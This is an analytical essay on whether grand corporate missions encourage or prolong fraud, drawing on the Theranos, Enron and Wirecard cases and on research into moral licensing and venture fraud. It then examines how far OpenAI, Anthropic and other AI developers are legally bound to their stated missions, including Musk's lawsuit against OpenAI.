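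In *Is Enron overpriced?*, McLean (2001) analyzed Enron's filings herself and asked how the company made its money. Its shares cost about 55 times its yearly earnings, more than two and a half times the ratio at Duke Energy, a competitor. But in the first nine months of 2000, Enron generated only $100 million in cash, and it would have lost cash without $410 million in tax breaks related to employees' share options. Its debt rose by $3.9 billion over the same period. Fastow, the finance chief, said to her of Enron's trading records, "We don't want anyone to know what's on those books."

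McLean did not accuse Enron of fraud, and her evidence would not have supported the charge. The hidden partnerships became a major story only in October 2001, when Smith and John Emshwiller reported how Enron had used them and how much Fastow had earned. Documents from people close to the company helped their reporting.

Jonathan Friedland, an editor at the *Journal*, argued that reporters cannot uncover a fraud without a whistleblower if the accountants and lawyers have approved the lies. He was probably right that they cannot prove one, but Weil and McLean both found good reasons for suspicion in Enron's published accounts. The Nation's *Enron, the Media and the New Economy* criticizes the media for rarely asking why Enron's earnings were rising quickly when its cash flow was not, which reporters could have asked without an inside source.

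### Wirecard: from accounts to addresses

When Wirecard joined the DAX in 2018, German business reporters had an attractive story about a young technology company replacing an old bank. Many told it that way, with exceptions such as the monthly *Manager Magazin*, which had questioned Wirecard's accounts in 2017.

Dan McCrum of the *Financial Times* had by then been writing about Wirecard for three years. An Australian hedge fund manager had pointed him towards the company, and in April 2015 he began a series of blog posts called "House of Wirecard", in which he used published accounts to question an apparent gap of €250 million in the balance sheet. Wirecard denied that anything was wrong, and its share price rose several-fold over the next few years. As an outsider, McCrum could show that the numbers looked odd, but Wirecard could always say that he had misunderstood a complicated business.

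Internal documents made that answer much harder to give. In January 2019, using files from Pav Gill, Wirecard's former lawyer in Singapore, the newspaper reported that a Wirecard executive was suspected of using forged contracts. McCrum's colleague Stefania Palma then visited the addresses of some of Wirecard's business partners in the Philippines and found that one was the home of a retired seaman. That October the paper published internal spreadsheets listing customers whose payments a partner in Dubai had supposedly processed. Reporters contacted the customers, and many said they had never heard of the partner. This article led to the special audit by KPMG.

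After Wirecard collapsed, German journalists asked why a British newspaper had done so much of the investigating. It was partly because Germans were proud of the company's success. The German regulator also encouraged readers to distrust the *Financial Times* by filing a criminal complaint against McCrum and Palma, which prosecutors later dropped. But much of the evidence was in Singapore, Dubai and Manila, and the key documents went to the *Financial Times* because it had been sceptical for years.

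### Critics as enemies of the cause

On the day Carreyrou's first article appeared, Holmes went on the American business channel CNBC. "This is what happens when you work to change things," she said, adding that first people think you're crazy, then they fight you, and then you change the world. She could have given the same reply whether her critics were right or wrong, so it gave viewers no information about how many tests ran on the Edison. It also presented criticism as a sign of progress. On its website, Theranos dismissed Carreyrou's sources as "anonymous, disgruntled former employees". When Parloff published his correction, the company's head of communications called the correction misleading too, in a letter that *Fortune* printed (Buchanan and Task (2015), in *Letter to the Editor*).

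Enron accused its critics of ignorance more often than of opposing progress. Skilling told McLean that people who raised questions had not gone through the business in detail and wanted "to throw rocks at us". He also called her questions unethical and hung up on her. Lay telephoned *Fortune*'s managing editor and implied that he should drop the article, but the editor refused. The charge of ignorance was weak, because people who analysed Enron for a living were confused too. When McLean asked a credit analyst at Standard & Poor's how the company made its money, he laughed and said, "If you figure it out, let me know."

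Wirecard said it was the victim of market manipulation and accused the *Financial Times* of colluding with short sellers, who borrow shares, sell them and hope to buy them back at a lower price. The newspaper and several of the short sellers' funds were based in London, which made it easier for Wirecard to appeal to German pride. The newspaper asked an outside law firm to investigate, and the firm found no evidence of collusion.

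Only Holmes relied on a moral mission to discredit critics. Enron discredited its critics for a while by appealing to the company's cleverness, and Wirecard did so by appealing to national loyalty.

Some critics did profit from a falling share price. Chanos made a great deal of money from Enron's collapse, having bet against the company before he spoke to McLean. Short sellers can exaggerate or choose a convenient moment to publish, and they can profit from a false rumour if the price falls for a few days, which is a good reason to check what they say. But Chanos bet against Enron because of what he had read in its filings, and the company's cash flow was the same whoever pointed it out to McLean. The executives who defended Enron also had a financial interest, because they owned its shares, so a journalist who ignored critics for that reason would have had to ignore the executives too.

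### How often do reporters get there first?

In February 2002, Chanos told a committee of the U.S. House of Representatives that short sellers or financial journalists had exposed almost every major American financial fraud of the previous decade. *The Press as a Watchdog for Accounting Fraud* (Miller, 2006) reports a smaller role for the press. Gregory Miller, then at Harvard Business School, collected 263 cases from 1987 to 2002 in which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had alleged accounting fraud. He searched an electronic archive of nearly 8,000 publications to see whether any had reported improper accounting before the company or the SEC announced it.

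The press reported the fraud first in 75 cases, or 29 percent. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *How often does the press beat the SEC to accounting fraud stories?* (2007), reporters in most of these cases were passing on allegations from analysts or lawsuits. They produced original analysis in only about 10 percent of all the cases. Share prices fell by an average of 12.6 percent when an article contained new information, and barely moved when it repeated what was already public. Specialist business publications accounted for 29 of the 75 cases, and Herb Greenberg, a columnist at the *San Francisco Chronicle*, accounted for five.

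Miller found no evidence that advertising revenue influenced the coverage, according to Talking Biz News' *Harvard prof*. That counts against one common explanation for weak reporting, but he did not test whether journalists went easier on companies with grand missions.

The 29 percent detection rate covers only frauds the SEC identified. Nobody knows how many it missed, so the share of all frauds that reporters catch is unknown. The agency may also prefer to publicise striking cases. An SEC official once said that about a third of its leads came from the financial press, so some cases may be in the sample because a reporter found them. Miller did not count false accusations, so a reporter who suspected every company would score very well on his measure. Theranos would not have been a typical case, since it was private and published no accounts for a reporter to analyse.

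### What the successful investigations shared

Weil, McLean, Carreyrou and the *Financial Times* reporters all tested specific claims that could have turned out to be true. They checked whether Enron's profits were arriving as cash, whether Theranos's results matched LabCorp's, and whether the customers on Wirecard's list recognised the name of the partner in Dubai. They did not need to establish whether the companies would change the world, which nobody can check in this way.

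The journalists who disproved the story also looked for evidence that did not depend on the chief executive's word. Published financial accounts were enough to raise doubts about Enron and Wirecard, but insiders and internal documents showed much more clearly what was wrong. Investigations that rely on such sources are slow and need somebody willing to take a risk. They also need editors who will put up with lawyers and angry telephone calls for months without knowing whether there will be a story.

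Parloff was right to ask, in May 2014, why Theranos was putting needles into people's arms if it needed only a drop of blood. But he asked Holmes rather than Cheung or Shultz, who had both left the company a few weeks earlier and could have told him.

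## Does a grand mission make misconduct more likely?

Theranos, Enron and Wirecard can't settle whether a grand mission makes misconduct more likely, because people study them for their scandals. Plenty of honest companies have missions just as grand, but their accurate accounts attract little attention. Reporters also like a company with a cause, so a fraud at a start-up that promised to save lives is more likely to become famous than one at a start-up that sold payroll software. Even if missions had no connection with fraud, many of the frauds people remember would involve grand missions.

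### A worked example

*Venture Fraud* (Dyck, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found that 1.85 percent of American start-ups founded since 2000 that had venture capital and had raised at least $10 million had been involved in detected fraud. Suppose that 185 of 10,000 such companies are fraudulent, and that 60 percent of the fraudulent companies and 50 percent of the honest ones have grand missions. The last two percentages are illustrative, since nobody seems to have measured the real ones.

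| | Grand mission | No grand mission | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent companies | 111 | 74 | 185 |
| Honest companies | 4,908 | 4,907 | 9,815 |
| Share that are fraudulent | 2.2% | 1.5% | 1.85% |

A grand mission is a weak warning sign of fraud, even though most of the fraudulent companies had one. Learning that a company has a grand mission raises the chance of fraud only from 1.85 percent to about 2.2 percent. An investor who avoided every such company would turn down 44 honest ones for each fraud. Even if all 185 fraudulent companies had grand missions, the chance of fraud at a company with one would be just 3.6 percent.

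A grand mission could make fraud more likely even if it is only a weak warning sign. In the example, companies with grand missions are about one and a half times as likely to be fraudulent as the others, and a regulator would want to know whether the missions were responsible. But the table would look the same if something else, such as a fashionable industry, encouraged both grand missions and fraud.

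Without the real percentages, researchers have mostly studied *corporate social responsibility* instead, meaning a company's voluntary efforts to help its staff, its neighbours or the environment. This is an imperfect substitute because a bank's donations to a children's hospital, for example, are separate from its business, while Theranos's good cause was the business itself.

### Does a good cause license cheating?

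A mission could cause misconduct through *moral licensing*, in which people behave worse after doing something good, or being associated with it, as if they had earned credit. *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, a 2017 paper by the economists List and Momeni, tested whether this happens at work. They hired more than 3,000 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, to transcribe images of text. They paid part of the wage in advance to make cheating tempting, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Corporate Social Responsibility Can Backfire*. A worker could keep the money without finishing the job, or falsely report that an image was unreadable. Some workers read that the firm would donate to UNICEF's education programmes, and one group also read that it would donate on their behalf.

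Workers who read about the donation were 20 percent more likely to cheat than those who did not read about it. When the message credited the donation to the workers, there were 30 percent more cheats than in the comparison group. The 2021 journal version of *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* covers more than 1,500 workers and reports an overall increase of 24 percent. These increases are relative to the comparison group's rate of cheating and are not shares of the whole workforce.

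In a second experiment, List and Momeni redirected part of the wage to the donation. Cheating rose by 25 percent when they redirected 5 percent of the wage, and by 53 percent when they redirected 29 percent. But some of these workers may have cheated because they resented earning less.

Burbano and Chiles (2018), in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct*, doubted that List and Momeni's finding applied to most employers. They pointed out that the main results were statistically significant only when workers were told that the firm was donating "on behalf of all workers who help us with this project". They argued that real companies seldom describe their good works this way. That objection is weaker for companies with grand missions. A founder who tells her staff that they are transforming medicine credits them with the good deed, much as List and Momeni did in their message.

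Burbano and Chiles (2022), in *Mitigating Gig and Remote Worker Misconduct*, later found the opposite effect. They hired 3,907 people on the same website to fill in contact forms on five interior designers' sites and, for a bonus, to phone the designers. The researchers secretly owned the sites and the phone numbers, so they could tell who had lied. In the comparison group, 22 percent of workers skipped at least one form they said they had completed, versus 19 percent of those who had read about the employer's social and environmental values. The share of workers who falsely claimed the bonus fell from about 11 percent to 9 percent.

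Neither difference was statistically significant until the researchers adjusted for workers' characteristics and other factors, including how long each worker spent on the job. Since skipping forms saves time, adjusting for time may have distorted the result. The effect of the values message also largely disappeared when the employer warned workers that it might check their work. Burbano and Chiles suspect that the warning made workers feel distrusted. If they are right, a company like Theranos, which both preached to its staff and spied on them, would get little extra honesty from the preaching.

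Grieder, Kistler and Schmitz (2023), in *The Hidden Benefits of CSR*, copied much of List and Momeni's design but measured generosity. After finishing a small online job, 2,365 people each received an extra dollar, which they could keep or give to an environmental charity. Those who had just learned that their employer donated to the charity gave an average of about 26 cents, compared with 21 cents in the group that heard nothing. Other workers learned that the job itself had helped companies to save energy, which is closer to having a mission. They found the work more meaningful but did not clearly give more.

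The broader research on moral licensing has also replicated poorly. In a founding study from 2001, people who first had the chance to hire a candidate from a disadvantaged group were then more willing to express a preference that looked prejudiced. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Licensing via Credentials*, repeated the study with 932 Americans. The effect was close to zero when the choice concerned ethnicity and reversed when the choice concerned gender.

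Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, repeated about 20 randomly chosen experiments from the field with two and a half times as many people. Licensing had appeared in 73 percent of the original findings but appeared in only 8 percent of the new ones. Another 20 percent of the new findings showed the reverse, with good behaviour leading to more good behaviour, and 72 percent showed neither effect. The one clear replication is relevant here because it involved people under-reporting income they had earned through a socially minded online platform.

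Donnelly and her colleagues could repeat only experiments that work online, which may have affected their results. *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (2025) combined 115 experiments with 21,770 participants. After correcting for journals' preference for positive results, it found a moderate licensing effect when other people were watching and none when nobody was. Perhaps people care less about feeling virtuous than about having a good reputation to draw on. If so, licensing might be more likely in a famous founder than in an anonymous online worker. But people generally commit fraud in private, so the finding may not apply to Holmes altering a drug company's report.

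### Cheating for the company

List and Momeni's workers cheated their employer, whereas Theranos and Enron deceived outsiders in ways that helped the company, at least for a time. Psychologists call this second kind *unethical pro-organizational behaviour*, as when a salesperson hides a product's defects to protect the firm. If missions encourage it by making people devoted to their employer, devoted employees should do more of it.

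People who identify more strongly with their employer tend to misbehave on its behalf slightly more. Dadaboyev, Paek and Choi (2023), in *Do gender, age and tenure matter when behaving unethically for organizations*, combined 31 samples covering 8,861 people and found a correlation of 0.19 between the two, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. That accounts for less than 4 percent of the differences between people in this kind of misconduct.

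People who say they cheat for the company may also be doing it for themselves. *The Role of Self-Interest in Unethical Pro-Organizational Behavior* (2024) pooled earlier research to compare the two motives. This kind of misconduct was more strongly correlated with characteristics connected with self-interest (0.33 on average) than with those connected with wanting to help others (0.09). Most of this research uses questionnaires, in which few people will admit to anything like securities fraud. Still, the results count against the idea that devoted employees lie purely for the cause. The motives are especially hard to separate at a start-up, because an employee with share options profits if the mission succeeds.

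### Good works during a fraud

Some companies look more socially responsible while they are committing fraud. *Corporate Social Responsibility and Financial Fraud* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2019) compared companies that shareholders had sued for fraud with similar companies that had not faced such a lawsuit. Using the dates of the alleged fraud given in the lawsuits, the researchers found that the sued companies' social-responsibility scores were higher during the fraud than before it, and higher than those of the matched companies.

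The study discussed in The D&O Diary's *What Can Corporate Social Responsibility Scoring Tell Us About Financial Fraud* (2025) is about alleged fraud, because its cases came from shareholder class actions, which rarely reach a verdict. The article puts the number of companies at 131 and wrongly describes them as convicted of fraud.

The scores add up a company's strengths, such as charitable giving or a volunteer programme, and subtract concerns such as tax disputes. Companies accused of fraud improved their scores by adding strengths. Li and his colleagues think managers did this strategically, to complement the false accounts. They found larger increases at companies with weak governance and at those in more religious states, where a reputation for good works may be worth more. Another possible explanation is that a company that reports false profits looks rich, and rich companies are expected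 to give to charity.

Whichever explanation is right, the good works came after the alleged fraud began, so they can't have caused it. Companies that fixed prices, by secretly agreeing with competitors what to charge, responded even later. *Corporate social responsibility and corporate misconduct* (Marcet and Ferrés, 2021) found that these companies expanded their responsibility programmes around the time competition authorities began investigating them, and not before. The timing suggests they were trying to repair their reputations rather than hide a crime.

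According to *Corporate social responsibility: An umbrella or a puddle on a rainy day?*, companies with better responsibility records suffer smaller short-term falls in their share price when financial wrongdoing becomes public. This could be the halo effect, with investors assuming that a decent company has made an isolated mistake, though in some cases they might be right.

The best test of public declarations of purpose is a study of the Business Roundtable, a group of chief executives of large American companies. In August 2019, 181 of them signed a statement that corporations should deliver value to everyone with a stake in them, including employees and communities, not just shareholders. *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?* (Raghunandan and Rajgopal, 2023) compared 141 of the signatories' companies with others of similar size in similar industries. The signatories' companies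 had broken environmental and labour laws more often and spent more on lobbying. Their carbon emissions were no better than their peers', and on some measures worse. They did not improve on any of these measures relative to other companies after the signing.

Commercial rating agencies nevertheless ranked the signatories as more responsible than their peers. Raghunandan and Rajgopal attribute this to such ratings tending to reward companies for disclosing a lot rather than for obeying the law. They also suggest that the statement may have been an attempt to distract regulators, but say they could not test this. Signing took little effort, since almost none of the chief executives had asked their boards for approval, according to other research the paper cites.

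This is good evidence that outsiders can learn little about a company's conduct from its declaration of purpose. It is weaker evidence about fraud, because the most common violations in the data concerned workplace safety, and a factory can break a safety rule through carelessness without its chief executive deceiving anyone. The 59 companies that signed later had records no worse than other companies', although that group was too small to support a firm conclusion.

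### Who controls the company

*Venture Fraud* examines causes of fraud that are unrelated to a company's purpose. Alexander Dyck, Freda Fang, Camille Hebert and Ting Xu used government enforcement actions, shareholder lawsuits and news reports to collect 614 cases of alleged fraud at American start-ups backed by venture capital. They included dismissed lawsuits because judges often dismiss cases for procedural reasons, but the main results held without them.

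Start-ups whose founders controlled the board were 88 percent more likely to commit fraud than those where investors had control or shared it. For example, if a company had a 1.5 percent chance of committing fraud under shared control, it would have about a 2.8 percent chance under founder control. The pattern also held when the same company was compared at different times, so it doesn't simply reflect some companies being more honest than others.

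Each additional investor was also associated with an 8.4 percent higher likelihood of fraud, perhaps because investors rely on one another to do the checking. Fraud was more common where founders would receive little unless the company did extremely well, which gives them a reason to gamble. Start-ups that first raised money during a boom, when investors were competing to get into deals, were also more likely to commit fraud later.

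Together, these governance factors predicted fraud 5.6 times as well as the founders' characteristics did. In a summary for ECGI, a corporate-governance research institute, the researchers conclude that the problem is "not mainly who founders are" but the incentives and constraints around them. That goes a little too far, because they mostly tested characteristics that a database can record, such as age, gender, education and whether someone had founded a company before. There is no comparable data on how honest founders are or how sincerely they believe in what they are doing.

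The study does not measure missions either, so it can't show that they are unimportant. A mission might contribute to founder control. Investors who think a founder is uniquely able to change the world may be more willing to let her keep control of the board and less likely to insist on a seat. In that case, some of the mission's effect would appear in the data as an effect of governance. Theranos, whose board was full of admirers, fits this possibility well.

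The findings apply less well to Enron and Wirecard, which were large listed companies. *The Dark Pyramid*, a study by Peter Stephenson, Richard Bolden and Morgen Witzel, may be more useful for them. The University of Exeter summarises it in *‘Making villains’ ignores wider truth behind corporate scandals*. The researchers studied Theranos, Enron, Wirecard and Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid painkiller OxyContin. They argue that blaming wicked leaders distracts from the auditors, analysts, regulators and journalists without whom the scandals could not have happened.

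The study is a useful corrective to accounts that put too much weight on a leader's talk of saving the world. Enron paid its auditor and Germany's regulator protected Wirecard, and neither fact depends on a mission. But the study has the same selection problem as the argument about missions. Arthur Andersen audited many companies besides Enron, and most of them did not collapse in fraud. A weak system helps explain why nobody stopped a fraud, but not why one company committed it and another did not.

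Stephenson also compares Holmes with Apple's Steve Jobs, who he says exaggerated and hoped to fulfill his promises later. The comparison works for her early promises about the device, but not for the drug-company reports she altered.

### Can a purpose keep a company honest?

A mission could also make misconduct less likely. Employees who care about a cause may refuse to betray it, as some of Theranos's laboratory staff did. A company known for its principles also has more to lose from a scandal.

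Research on companies' actual conduct gives this idea some support. In *Corporate Social Responsibility and Corporate Misconduct*, Velte (2026) reviewed 54 studies, most of them on Chinese or American companies. At least 15 found less financial fraud at companies that performed better on social responsibility, and only two found more. Velte's tally gives studies that found tiny effects the same weight as studies that found large ones.

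A bigger difficulty is that researchers can count only detected frauds. Li and his colleagues note that regulators may take action against responsible-looking companies less often because those companies improved their image while committing fraud. If so, some of the apparently honest companies in these studies may have been better at avoiding suspicion.

Velte also separates what companies do from what they report about it. Studies of social-responsibility reports, which are closer to a mission narrative, had mixed results. Two linked the reports with more financial fraud, two with less, and one found no clear relationship. Treating employees well may be a better sign of careful management than publishing a report about it.

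The best-known research on purpose and performance makes a similar distinction. Claudine Gartenberg, Andrea Prat and George Serafeim used employee surveys rather than mission statements. Employees said whether their work had special meaning, whether they were proud of what the company accomplished, and whether they felt good about its contribution to the community. Companies whose employees gave strong answers later had better profits and share returns, provided that the employees also thought management had set a clear direction. Raghunandan and Rajgopal object that this approach assumes a company has fulfilled its purpose if its employees feel good about working there. Many of Enron's employees believed in what they were doing, so Enron would probably have scored well.

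Stated values alone seem to have much less effect. Raghunandan and Rajgopal cite a 2015 study by Luigi Guiso, Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales, which found no connection between the values companies advertised on their websites and what the companies were worth. They also cite a survey of executives in which companies whose daily habits matched their stated values reported more ethical behaviour, more innovation and higher productivity. Executives are not neutral judges of their own companies' ethics, but a value plausibly has more effect when people act on it.

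A cause can also help a company hire and motivate workers. Chicago Booth describes an experiment in which List and two colleagues set up a real data-collection business. Mentioning that the work would help underprivileged children increased interest in the job by 26 percent, compared with 33 percent for raising the pay from $11 to $15 an hour. The people who joined for the cause also worked faster and for longer. So honest founders have good commercial reasons to adopt a grand mission, and many presumably do, which makes the mission even less useful for telling them from dishonest ones.

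### Cause, prolong or accompany?

The evidence that missions cause misconduct is weak. Moral licensing would be the most direct way for a mission to cause it, but that effect has mostly failed to replicate, and the two main experiments on employees found opposite results. Devotion to an employer is only weakly associated with cheating on its behalf. Research on how deception develops suggests that grand promises can push founders towards fraud, but a promise of enormous profits could do that as easily as a mission.

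The case that missions prolong misconduct once it has begun is stronger. At Theranos, the mission delayed objections from some staff and persuaded directors to vouch for a machine they had not examined. The research on share prices suggests that a good reputation also softens the reaction when wrongdoing comes to light. It is harder to say how much time a mission adds. About five and a half years passed between Holmes's altered reports and the first newspaper exposé, compared with four years of corrected accounts at Enron and about five years of alleged losses at Wirecard. On these rough dates, a moral mission protected Theranos for about as long as a reputation for cleverness protected Enron and national pride protected Wirecard. Theranos's mission also attracted employees who later reported the company, which probably offset some of the delay.

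Grand missions probably often accompany misconduct without causing it. Start-ups need a grand story to raise venture capital, and they operate under conditions that make fraud easier, such as a powerful founder and a product that few people understand. An investment boom may produce both more grand missions and more misconduct, because investors with too much money will fund companies with bigger stories and check them less.

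Researchers could test this fairly directly with the cases that Dyck and his colleagues have collected. They could compare what each start-up said about its purpose when it first raised money, before any alleged fraud began, with what similar start-ups that nobody has accused said at the same stage. Readers who didn't know which companies were later accused would rate how grand each mission was and whether it was a moral one. If the accused companies had grander missions even when founder control, industry and the state of the market were the same, the case for a causal effect would be much stronger.

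## What do AI developers say they are for, and who can hold them to it?

The leaders of Theranos and Wirecard could have reworded or dropped their companies' missions whenever they liked, and no court could have ordered Theranos to make blood tests cheap or Wirecard to do away with cash. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, have written their missions into legal documents and given certain people the power to act on them. How much this restrains the two companies depends on who those people are, what they can find out and whether they ever say no.

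### Humanity as the beneficiary

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has a charter that commits it to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". Google DeepMind says it wants "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) quotes all three statements and finds them remarkably similar.

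Two other large developers describe their purposes differently. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, has promised everyone a "personal superintelligence", which is closer to a product than a cause. Elon Musk founded xAI, now part of SpaceX, to understand the universe, a scientific ambition that people could admire without expecting to benefit from it.

In its tax return for 2023, OpenAI said it was building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its return for 2024 omitted both the word "safely" and the phrase about financial return. Critics have mostly complained about the loss of "safely", but a tax return only summarises a charity's mission. The binding version is in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation. The Delaware Department of Justice described that version in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), and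 its description included the "safe development and distribution" of the technology. So OpenAI dropped safety from a summary of its mission, but apparently not from its legal obligations. The loss of the phrase about financial return may be more revealing, because a company that hopes to sell shares to the public needs to generate one.

Anthropic's wording has changed too. On a programmer's blog, Willison (2026) found that the company's 2021 charter referred to the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and that later versions replaced this with humanity's long-term benefit. The newer wording gives directors a better reason to accept short-term losses, but it is harder to check because the long-term results aren't known yet.

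These missions are civilizational in a way that even Theranos's was not. They are supposed to benefit everybody, including people who will never use the product, but the developers also say it could be a catastrophe for those same people, which Holmes never said of her blood test. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Anthropic also warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in the filing for its share offering, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

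A developer with a mission like this has promised both to build a technology and to protect people from it. It can use the mission to justify either speeding up or slowing down, so a breach is very hard to prove. The Basis Point Insight opinion article *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End* argues that companies can't be held accountable without specific, measurable goals and deadlines, and none of these missions has any.

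### OpenAI: a charity in control

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it added a for-profit arm that capped what investors could earn. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Company Structure and Mandate* (2026), OpenAI proposed in December 2024 to free that arm from the nonprofit's control, and its leaders said they needed the change to raise more money. Legal scholars, former employees and others wrote an open letter, "Not For Private Gain", asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan. After both attorneys general pressed OpenAI, it agreed to leave the nonprofit in charge.

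The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls a *public benefit corporation*, a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose that directors must weigh alongside shareholders' returns. The terms are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed that October:

- The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
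- On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow.
- The company must publish a report every year on its progress towards the mission.
- The foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in the company's mission or control.

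California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can take a dispute over these terms to a San Francisco court. He also supervises charities, and under charity law he can ask a judge to remove directors or recover misused assets. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, legally represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". A member of the public who thinks OpenAI has betrayed its mission generally cannot sue and has to persuade one of these officials to act.

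The memorandum leaves some large gaps. It sets no penalties. Directors must consider only the mission when deciding on safety and security, but they may weigh it against profit on everything else. The foundation also keeps control only while it holds a special class of shares, and the memorandum allows the foundation's board to give them up.

### Anthropic: a trust and seven founders

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation that no charity controls. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) calls its public benefit status a bigger deal than OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. That seems wrong, because OpenAI's company is also a public benefit corporation, and a charity controls it.

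Anthropic's directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people the company affects, and the public purpose. Shareholders who think the directors have failed to do so can sue under Delaware law if together they own at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million. A judge could order the directors to weigh the purpose properly, but the law protects directors who made an informed decision without a conflict of interest. The public has no right to sue, so enforcing the mission in court is left to investors, who will often be better off if Anthropic neglects it.

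The directors also choose how to measure the public benefit. Experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) say this gives the company wide leeway. One of them, the law professor Stavros Gadinis, thinks public benefit status matters most when someone offers to buy the company. Twitter's directors could hardly refuse Musk's high price, even if they doubted he would be a good owner, but a public benefit corporation's directors could take such doubts into account.

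The stronger safeguard is supposed to be the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023) describes the plan, in which experts gradually gain the power to elect most of the board. The three lawyers who wrote it advised Anthropic on the trust's design, so they know it well but are not neutral.

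Three groups have held the votes at Anthropic since its share offering in November 2026. The trust holds a single share that elects a majority of the directors. The seven founders jointly hold another, which carries 50.1 percent of the votes on almost everything else, including the remaining board seats. Public shareholders hold the other 49.9 percent, and Anthropic told them in its filing that they generally cannot affect the outcome of any vote. The founders' share disappears once fewer than three of them remain in the group that holds it.

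The trust can replace directors who neglect the mission, but it has no authority over strategy or daily management, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). The founders can also overrule the trust if Anthropic's employees, who have their own class of shares, vote with them, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. This arrangement secures the mission against Wall Street, but much less against the people who run the company.

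Outsiders also had trouble finding out what the trust's rules were. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German translation of a *Wall Street Journal* article, reported a few weeks before the offering that Anthropic had not disclosed some of the provisions that govern the trust. The blogger loops, in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), could not rule out that an unpublished voting agreement specified how the trust should appoint directors. In the filing, Anthropic described the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The company declined to comment when Reuters asked about the arrangements, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026).

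### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, an ordinary for-profit company, and its mission has no legal force of its own. DeepMind's founders spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, until Google ended the talks in 2021. In 2025 Google deleted a promise not to build weapons from its published AI principles, and didn't need anyone's permission to do so. Its old motto, "Don't Be Evil", was prominent in its 2004 share prospectus but wasn't binding either. An investor could sue Alphabet over a specific false statement, but a court would probably treat "benefit humanity" as puffery.

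Meta is an ordinary company too, and Zuckerberg controls most of its votes. Musk set up xAI in Nevada as a benefit corporation, but it gave up that status in 2024.

| Developer | What makes the mission binding | Who can enforce it | What they could obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The charters of the nonprofit and the company, and the 2025 memorandum | Attorneys general of California and Delaware; the foundation; large shareholders, to a limited extent | Court orders, new directors, a halt to a model's release |
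| Anthropic | The company's charter and the trust's special share | The trust; shareholders with a large enough stake | New directors, or an order to weigh the public purpose |
| Google DeepMind | Nothing | Nobody | Nothing |
| Meta | Nothing | Nobody | Nothing |
| xAI | Nothing since 2024 | Nobody | Nothing |

### Musk's lawsuit

The biggest attempt to enforce an AI developer's mission in court failed because it came too late. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and donated to it until 2017, accused the organisation, Sam Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, of breaching a charitable trust and unjustly enriching themselves, and Microsoft of helping them. He wanted hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

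Musk had three years to sue, so the case depended on when the alleged breach happened. OpenAI argued that he sued too late, since his donations had stopped in 2017 and it had set up its for-profit arm in 2019. Musk replied that the breach was complete only in 2023, when a $10 billion investment from Microsoft removed the caps on profit, as the Daily Journal explains in *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*.

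In May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, some of it about Altman's candour, nine jurors took about two hours to find that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed both claims as "untimely". Nobody ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. The jurors also did not decide on OpenAI's argument that Musk had behaved badly himself by trying to hire its staff for a rival business, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

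OpenAI's lawyers also argued on the substance that Musk's donations came without conditions and that the company had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind. Musk called the verdict a technicality and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). Gonzalez Rogers suggested that the appeal would be difficult because the date was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's finding.

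The ruling does not clear OpenAI of wrongdoing or prevent an attorney general from suing. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has ten years to bring a charitable-trust case, though he would have to explain why he accepted the restructuring in 2025.

### A year under the memorandum

The best evidence that OpenAI's mission restrains the company comes from Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs its Safety and Security Committee. He testified at Musk's trial that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, that its requests for more information had caused other delays, and that the company had not resisted.

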